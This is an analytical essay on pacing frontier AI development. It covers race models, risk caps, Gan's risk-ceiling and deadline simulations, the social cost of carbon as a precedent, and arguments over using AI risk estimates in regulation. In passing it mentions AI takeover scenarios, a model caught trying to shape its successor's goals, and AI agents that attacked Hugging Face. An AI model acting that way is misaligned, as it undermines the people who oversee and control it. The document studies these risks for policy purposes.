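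2PM nonetheless tells executives that waiting does not eliminate risk and that risk is instead "outrun". This advice fits the second case but is wrong in the first. For AI, whether it is right depends on how much of the danger comes from systems already in use and how much from building the next ones, and no one has measured either.

### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also be valuable because it gives people time to learn. According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible.

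For example, suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 100, and a 20 percent chance of causing permanent harm of 300. Adopting it now has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20. Suppose also that a few years of trials would reveal whether it is safe, but the delay would cut its value to 90. Society would then adopt it only if the trials showed it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72.

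If society could undo half of the harm, adopting now would be worth 50, and waiting would still be better. Adopting now is better only when the lasting harm is below 40, because society can then use the technology, discover the problem and stop without losing much.

Without the trials, society would learn nothing by waiting. It would face the same gamble later for a smaller prize, and the expected value would fall from 20 to 12. If Bostrom is right, society learns most from a pause when the system already exists but is not yet in wide use. Limited trials help only if they don't cause the irreversible harm themselves.

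### Rivals who would both rather wait

Unlike a planner, companies and governments that wait have to worry that someone else will go first. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's early work, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can lead people to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this fear into a model of two rivals racing to launch AGI. The first to launch pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. The expected payoffs are

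leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. For example, let π = 0.8, V = 50, D = 200 and I = 8, and suppose the follower receives nothing.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| This player launches first | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 8 | −8 |
| The other player launches first | −0.2 × 200 | −40 |
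| Nobody launches | | 0 |

Both players would be better off if nobody launched. But a player who is sure that the other will launch loses 8 by going first, instead of 40. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad changes these losses to 368 and 400. The advantage of going first is still 32, so a worse catastrophe does not weaken the incentive to race.

The next table shows how valuable AGI has to be before someone launches it.

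| Who decides | Lowest V for a launch if D = 200 | Lowest V for a launch if D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals in a race | 10 | 10 |
| One player with no rival | 60 | 510 |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | 110 | 1,010 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region", because racing players launch there even though they expect launching to leave them worse off. The gap grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

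The result depends on what each player expects the other to do. A player who expects the other to hold back gets 0 by waiting and −8 by launching, so prefers to wait. Mutual restraint is therefore as stable as the race throughout the suicide region, provided each side trusts the other. Tan describes a similar result in a model from the research organization RAND, where cooperation becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that the race has already begun and that each side should expect the other to keep accelerating.

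The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever launches. If each player thinks its own system is safer, it has an extra reason to go first, which grows with the severity of the catastrophe. With D at 200, a player who puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent gains another 20 by going first. But if the rival would launch later, with more testing and an 85 percent chance of success, leaving the launch to the rival would avoid an expected loss of 10. Tan's basic model leaves out this benefit because it gives both players the same amount of safety research.

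### Changing the incentives

A player in Tan's race would wait as long as the planner does if it faced a private penalty of 2D for an unsafe launch. Nobody could pay this penalty after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they launch without independent safety certification. He admits that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some launches.

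Sharing the prize can also discourage racing. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 45 percent of V would raise the racing threshold from 10 to 110, the same as the planner's. The required share approaches half as the cost of the catastrophe grows. Sharing works only if both players believe that the winner would share the prize, which is difficult if AGI gives the winner the power to refuse.

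Verification could help rivals trust each other while neither is close to launching, but Tan warns that near the end of the race it could reveal that one side is about to win and push the other into a hasty launch. He expects smaller disasters to have little effect on the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. The RAND result suggests that such disasters could help if they convinced each side that the other was frightened enough to stop. OpenAI delayed some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but one company's response to its own security failure is weak evidence of whether rivals would stop together.

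*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

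In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size, so a subsidy for AI companies could improve safety or worsen it. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would raise safety spending without relying on each company to choose it.

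## Ceilings on monthly risk and deadlines on delay

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI, which means controlling how fast it advances. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories and reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out rules that the United States could adopt on its own. One would cap the existential risk each company creates per month, which would turn a hazard rate into a legal limit.

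The group's first plan was more ambitious. In July it proposed a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Semafor compared that plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

### Four ways to slow down

The August post offers four options:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their strongest models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
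- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies would have to devote, say, 70 percent to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research. They would publish the code and results of the safety research, so that nobody gains by disguising other work as safety.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
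- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

The AI Futures Project considers the pause a stopgap and a well-run risk cap the ideal. A fixed limit on computing power mostly delays progress early on, while AI systems are still fairly weak. The group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. A risk cap would also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it caught trying to shape its successor's goals.

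Under the cap, several assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Current practice is far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company's safety policy below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because the policies often use unmeasurable terms such as "severe". The AI Futures Project points out that METR's existing report on the companies' risks contains no numerical estimates.

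### The arithmetic behind 1 percent

The group derives its figure from an example in which AI, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating the top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time. The risk cap would lower that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. According to the post, this means an average of roughly 1 percent a month for three companies.

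A total risk of 40 percent is a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 0.51/54 is 0.95 percent per company per month. The post doesn't state the period it used, but 18 months fits its answer. But 18 months is how long development takes at full speed, and the cap is supposed to slow it down. The next table shows the effect of a period one year longer.

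| Length of the period | Average monthly hazard per company for a 40% total | Total risk if each company averages 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 59% |

With a year of delay, companies that averaged 1 percent risk a month would miss the 40 percent target by a wide margin. The AI Futures Project adds that the cap would have to be higher than the average, because the early months are less dangerous than the later ones.

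The post compares its limit with that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high, and it applies to all of humanity instead of one aircraft's passengers. An aircraft flying nonstop at the aviation limit would take more than 1,100 years to accumulate a 1 percent risk. The AI Futures Project calls its limit enormously high, but thinks companies might find even 1 percent extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so quickly.

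It also lists weaknesses of the cap. Assessors may be wrong, and companies will press them for lower numbers. A government could use a disputed estimate to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder with a limit on computing power that applies to everyone. A monthly limit gives companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years to pay off, and it doesn't account for the risk that a competitor will steal or copy a model. People would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A billion deaths would be unmistakable, but governments might lose the power to intervene long before that happened. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data center, is more useful but harder to agree on.

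### Gan's model

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. A government that wanted to limit both dangers could therefore set a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline requiring each AI milestone to arrive no more than a year later than it would at full speed. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) to find out when a government could meet both.

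In the model, an AI lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed the lab spends 50 percent of it on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers. Capability rises from 0, when AI can automate all coding, to 1, when it beats the top experts. More computing power and better AI to do the research both speed up this rise. Halving the share for capability research slows progress by only about 30 percent.

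Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model:

hazard rate = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

h is the monthly hazard of operating a model at the current level of capability, and k is the hazard of each further advance. Both rise steeply as capability grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distinguished the risk of existing technology from the risk of advances. Because of the factor e^(−S), the hazard halves each time S grows by 0.69.

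When safety research gets the usual 5 percent of computing power, a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Adding computing power brings diminishing returns. Devoting all of it to safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

The last block is the value of the services customers receive. It depends on how much computing power serves customers and how good the models are, so they lose when the lab takes computing power away from them or when better models arrive late.

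### Can a government keep both promises?

Gan sets the ceiling at a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, which is looser than the AI Futures Project's 1 percent. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard rate can exceed 1. At this rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94 percent.)

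The final model's hazard is thus about 57 times the ceiling, and safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the permitted delay adds 12.

If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, each halving takes longer. At 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed productivity, the lab would need all 30 months. Below that, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. With a true 1 percent ceiling for each company, the minimum rises to 0.64 of the assumed productivity.

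Even a productivity of 0.57 may be too low, because a lab that devotes everything to safety never develops the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that works in practice and finds "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the lab stops development and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original path of development a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the lab needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to advance at the original pace, and it puts the rest into safety research.

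This policy meets both conditions if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for full speed in the fitted scenario. At the assumed productivity, the risk is 2 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that meets both conditions nor rule one out.

Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the five-year value of AI services because services after month 30 are far more valuable. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, customers would wait four years and lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

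A government confident in the assumed productivity could choose a version that gives up less service. The lab would learn for 7.5 months and then keep serving customers while it developed stronger models. This would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services and leave a risk of 8 percent.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) describes a milder policy that delays no milestone. The lab takes extra computing power for safety only from customers, and takes relatively more of it early. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The policy lowers the risk from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the risk at full speed is only 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

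### The ceiling does less than the learning

Most of the fall from 75 to 8 percent comes from a year of safety research at the start. The ceiling alone guarantees very little, because a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.48, which implies a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed.

Gan also simulated a lab that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the computing power it saves into safety research. The risk under this rule is about 65 percent. The table compares it with other rules, each set to delay some milestone by a year. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every column.

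| Rule | Risk with safety research as productive as assumed | Risk if it is half as productive | Risk if its productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Pause, with safety research | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to customers | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 65% | 96% | 10% |
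| Older models for AI research | 68% | 81% | 56% |

The ceiling, which the AI Futures Project considers the ideal, is among the worst rules in the first two columns and the best in the last. It slows development late, when the lab is already operating dangerous models. If safety research is weak, the lab spends many months at the ceiling and the hazard adds up. Late delay is worthwhile if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as the AI Futures Project expects.

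Gan's simulated lab also has fewer options than the companies the group has in mind. It can't switch to a safer design or withdraw a misbehaving model, and it doesn't start extra safety research until it reaches the ceiling. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence against waiting until the ceiling to act than against having a ceiling.

Learning early works only if the lessons still apply to later models. If half the knowledge became obsolete as capability rose, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be 7% more productive than assumed, and the lab couldn't rely on it. If research on stronger models were also three times as productive, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would move from the start to the ninth month. Bostrom's case for a late pause rests on a similar assumption.

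### The number nobody has measured

Gan's main contribution is to show that whether a government can keep both promises depends on the productivity of safety research, meaning how much a month of work reduces the hazard. Nobody has measured this. Researchers can test whether a new method makes a model cheat less often on a set of tasks, but they can't observe how much that lowers the chance of a takeover.

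The 8.3 percent a month in the model comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk cap would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual share of safety research and no growth in computing power, and calculates how productive the research must be to produce that reduction. If the group had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, refitting the model with the same ceiling would raise the minimum time from 17 months to about 32, and no policy could meet the deadline.

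Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent instead of 75 and found the same minimum productivities, 0.57 and 0.69, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the ceiling is a total of 0.0102 a month. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent but would accept the original ceiling of 0.0492 needs a productivity of only about 0.35.

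Several other assumptions in the model favor the regulator: the lab obeys the rules, assessors measure the hazard correctly, and the danger ends once AI beats the top experts. The model also has computing power growing at the same rate whatever the government does, although a company that loses customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that growth. DICE has the same weakness, because it fixes the paths of population and productivity in advance.

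### The case against pacing, and for going further

Some of Gan's results support critics of a slowdown. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares of computing power raise the risk from 75 to 80 percent, and a rule that allows only older models in AI research raises it to 92 percent. Both policies prolong the time that dangerous systems are in operation. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the lab would then have more computing power and pass through the dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that going through those stages faster adds no danger.

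The most common objection concerns China. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies depend on copying American models and algorithms, so a slower United States would slow them too. It also argues that racing ahead with poor security could give China the results. The group hopes China would choose to slow down as well, but the early signs were discouraging. In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

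Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, raises the more practical problem that nobody knows what pacing means. Supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver, and many proposed mechanisms are flawed. Leicht regards a complete halt as a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position, but expects governments to try some form of pacing and wants them to have a workable version ready.

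Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. The risk in Gan's equation also depends on policy, ranging from 2 percent to more than 75 percent. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

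By then the AI Futures Project's own blog was publishing arguments against relying on safety assessments for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes rules under which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model, so commercial pressure would decide the doubtful cases and companies would continue with official approval. Westover adds that such rules might act too late, like a driver who plans to brake only at the edge of a cliff. This fits Gan's simulation, in which a lab that waits until it reaches the ceiling gains little unless safety research improves a great deal. Westover also concedes to critics of pacing that auditors might hold development back too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

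The group now prefers to limit computing power directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited figures on their use of computing power and use at most 15 percent of it for capability research. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover. In Gan's scenario, where minimum shares of computing power produce a year's delay, the risk is only 16 percent, so a model fitted to the group's judgments gives a more hopeful estimate than the group's own view.

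Companies have so far offered much less than a year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Amodei, its CEO, also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate the effects. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

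| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days after every advance | About 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all office work |
| Waiting 60–90 days after every advance | 3.5–5 months until AI can do nearly all office work |

For comparison, a one-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario, with computing power held constant, would lower the risk from 75 to 72 percent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop the car.

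Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is too short for that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In Gan's feasibility calculation, an agreement that allowed five years of delay instead of one would lower the minimum productivity at which both promises might be possible from 0.57 to 0.22.

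## Whether such numbers should set rules

A legal cap on monthly AI risk would give an estimate of danger the force of law. The United States has tried something similar with the social cost of carbon, the discounted damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies began using it in 2008 to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules, and in 2025 the White House told them to stop in nearly all cases.

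### The official price of a ton of carbon

In 2006 the US agency that sets fuel economy standards valued lower carbon emissions at zero because published estimates varied so widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero" (Metcalf and Stock 2017, *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*). Later that year the fuel economy agency recommended $33 a ton for worldwide damage, while the Environmental Protection Agency used $40 or $68, depending on the discount rate, even though both had started from the same survey of research.

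In 2010 a working group from several agencies replaced these figures with a single set. The table shows how the official value changed afterward, in dollars of different years.

| Period | Value per ton | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016, after updates | $36 for emissions in 2015 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017–2020 | $1 to $8 | 7% and 3% | United States only |
| 2021 | $51 for emissions in 2020 | 3% | Worldwide |
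| 2023 | $190 for emissions in 2020 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Since 2025 | No official value | | |

The first row comes from *Social cost of carbon*, a legal summary. The other rows are based on the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) and *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024).

Donald Trump's first administration kept similar models but counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the value at a 3 percent discount rate to about a sixth of what it had been. Supporters argue that US rules should serve Americans. Opponents reply that damage abroad also hurts Americans, and that US emissions cuts may persuade other countries to make their own. Raising the discount rate to 7 percent reduced the value further, to $1. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, defends that rate as the long-run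 return on the New York Stock Exchange.

The estimated social cost of carbon rose under Joe Biden mainly because the EPA used newer models and a lower discount rate. For emissions in 2030, at a 2.5 percent discount rate, the working group's models gave $89 a ton and the EPA's newer ones gave $140. Lowering the rate to 2 percent then raised the figure to $230, according to *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. Each change raised the figure by about 60 percent. The EPA used three damage functions, and *Technical Elements*, a guide to its method, treats their similar results as a sign of robustness. But the EPA (2024) acknowledged that its estimates leave out many kinds of climate damage, so all three could be too low.

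In January 2025 Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. He told agencies to consider emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and not to put a dollar value on them because the uncertainties, including future economic growth, population and discount rates, are "too great". Pindyck had also accused the models of false precision, but he favored early cuts in emissions.

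The new policy had its first big test in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the agency expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tons of emissions by 2055 but assigned no cost to them. The EPA's four scenarios ranged from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion.

A rough calculation, ignoring inflation and the timing of emissions, shows how much the result depends on the missing number. At $51 a ton, the extra emissions would cost about $420 billion, and the most favorable scenario would still show a gain. Above $111 a ton, that gain becomes a loss. At $190, the emissions would cost about $1.6 trillion, and the loss would be more than $650 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which restores the climate costs and counts fuel savings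 more fully, estimates that repealing the standards for light-duty vehicles alone would cause a loss of $700 billion or more through 2050.

The objection to uncertain numbers has also spread to harms that scientists understand much better. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of soot and ozone in a power plant rule because doing so had given the public "a false sense of precision". In Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, an EPA spokesperson says the agency still considers these effects. But an effect without a dollar value adds nothing to the total of costs and benefits.

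States can still use the social cost of carbon, and a new energy plan from Virginia's governor refers to it (Pope, 2026, *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*). Federal policy has continued in the other direction. In September the EPA repealed its carbon standards for power plants, according to Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*. Their organization is suing over the repeal.

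While it lasted, the single official value for the social cost of carbon made rules comparable. At $51 a ton, a rule that cuts emissions for $30 a ton passes and one that costs $80 a ton fails, whichever agency proposes it. Agencies used the value in more than 150 regulatory actions. But officials could move it from $8 to $190 largely by changing the discount rate and whose losses counted, neither of which is a finding about the climate. Metcalf and Stock had defended the official value on the grounds that the process behind it would keep producing better estimates. That process depended on a working group that a president could abolish with one order, and an office for estimating AI risk would be just as vulnerable if it existed only by executive order.

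### The case against using AI risk estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such estimates at all. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the release of open AI models has to justify the ban to the people who would have used them. If it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where the probability came from.

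A probability can be estimated from past frequency. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the result by 20 percent. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

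A theory of the process could substitute for past cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable law connects small AI failures to large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only existing systems.

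Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The forecasters' past scores can't settle which group to believe, because scoring barely penalizes overestimating rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the exact probability of everything, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better one by Brier score.

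That figure is too high for a tournament because it assumes that the two answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same ones, about 80,000 questions would be enough. A test with only rare events could be much shorter. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, they have probably been overestimating, since that would occur only 5 percent of the time if the forecasts were right. A test could therefore detect overestimation in principle, but the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, and skill at predicting floods or plane crashes might not carry over to AI.

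Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities for rare events as well, partly because stating them makes forecasters accountable. Accountability works for predictions about AI progress, which people can check within a few years, but not for predictions of extinction.

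### Can a government avoid the number?

A common reply is that doing nothing also implies a probability. Suppose a policy costs C and would remove a fraction r of the risk of a loss L. If p is the probability of the loss, the policy is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

The break-even probability is C/(rL). A government that rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if p were lower than this.

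In an American example, L is the loss from the deaths of 340 million people, which is $3,400 trillion at the $10 million per life that Jones uses. The table gives the break-even probability for a cheap and an expensive policy, without discounting.

| Cost of the policy | If it removes 10% of the risk | If it removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| $3 trillion | 0.9% | 9% |

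The reply is right that leaving out the number isn't neutral, as the repeal of the vehicle standards showed. But an official can reject a policy without believing that p is low. They might put the risk of extinction at 3 percent and still reject the $3 trillion policy because it would remove only 1 percent of that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger. If they are right, r is negative and no probability of catastrophe could justify the policy.

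Defenders of the estimates also argue that they need to meet only a low standard when the stakes are so high. This holds for the $100 billion policy, which passes at both the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the specialists' 3 percent even if it removes only 1 percent of the risk. But if the $3 trillion policy removes 10 percent of the risk, it passes at 3 percent and fails at 0.38 percent, so the decision depends on a disagreement that nobody can resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the high-stakes argument to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward is decisive. A finite L avoids that problem, but a small chance that a policy would cause a catastrophe then counts as much as an equal chance that it would prevent one.

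A more modest defense is that a range of estimates can rank policies even if nobody knows the level of risk. If two policies cost the same and one removes twice as much of the risk, that one is better at any p above zero. When costs differ, the ranking can depend on the level of risk. Suppose one policy costs $100 billion and removes 10 percent of the risk, and another costs $1 trillion and removes 40 percent. The second is better only if p is above about 0.09 percent. Both tournament groups would choose the second policy, but someone who put the risk at 0.01 percent would reject both policies.

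All three replies require an estimate of r, which surveys rarely ask for. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate economists can at least describe a world without climate policy and measure a rule's effect against it. A world without AI safety work is hard to define, because AI companies try to make their systems controllable for customers who want products that follow instructions.

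### Limits on computing power, capability and risk

Existing AI rules mostly avoid putting a probability on catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit.

| Limit | What a regulator checks | Where a probability comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Operations used in training | Nowhere |
| Capability | What a model can do, and which safeguards it has | Optional, when choosing the limit |
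| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Every time someone applies the limit |

The European Union's AI Act uses the first kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A company can count operations before training begins, and outsiders can verify the figure fairly easily. But the count is becoming a worse measure of danger, because better algorithms reduce the operations needed to train a model of the same ability each year. An American executive order that President Trump has since rescinded set its threshold at 10²⁶. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

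Companies prefer limits on capability. Anthropic's policy, for example, matches specific abilities with safety measures. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also relies mainly on capability. Companies that sign it agree to define levels of risk by what a model can do, and they may add estimates of risk. A company can then test a model and respond without calculating the chance of a disaster. But someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to matter, and that decision involves a judgment about likelihood, even if nobody writes it down.

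A limit on risk, such as the proposed 1 percent monthly cap, makes that judgment explicit. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and her coauthors think this kind of limit is best in principle, because it specifies directly how much harm society will accept and doesn't lock in safety measures that may become outdated. They also warn that it rewards companies for producing low estimates. They advise choosing an acceptable risk first, using it to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then relying mainly on limits on those capabilities.

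In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements on these questions from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). As a group, the experts wanted risk estimates to inform decisions but were exactly neutral on letting the estimates determine them.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify limits | 1.56 |
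| Companies may play down risks to stay within limits | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk limits should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Computing power alone should not show that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Computing power should identify models that need a closer look | 0.68 |
| Exceeding a risk limit should automatically block release | 0.00 |

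Respondents from private companies leaned against using computing power to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favored it (0.79). The survey had no question on whether limits are a good way to govern AI, which may have made limits look more popular than they are. The answers date from autumn 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

### Rules that need no best guess

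A regulator could set capability limits with a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than the load they expect. The EU's code similarly asks companies to allow a margin for errors in their assessments. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous at 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores can be 4 points too low, and companies need six months to prepare safeguards. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, it will rise 7 points in those six months, so preparation has to start at 169 (180 − 4 − 7). This margin covers errors in measurement and timing, but it doesn't help if the experts are wrong and the danger begins at 160.

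Another method is to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable," which means requiring every safety measure whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit. A rule like this can apply to risks that fall between British nuclear regulators' two limits. It needs no estimate of the total risk, but officials still have to judge how much each measure helps. Requiring the "best available technology" avoids that judgment too, but the best available safeguards for AI may not be good enough.

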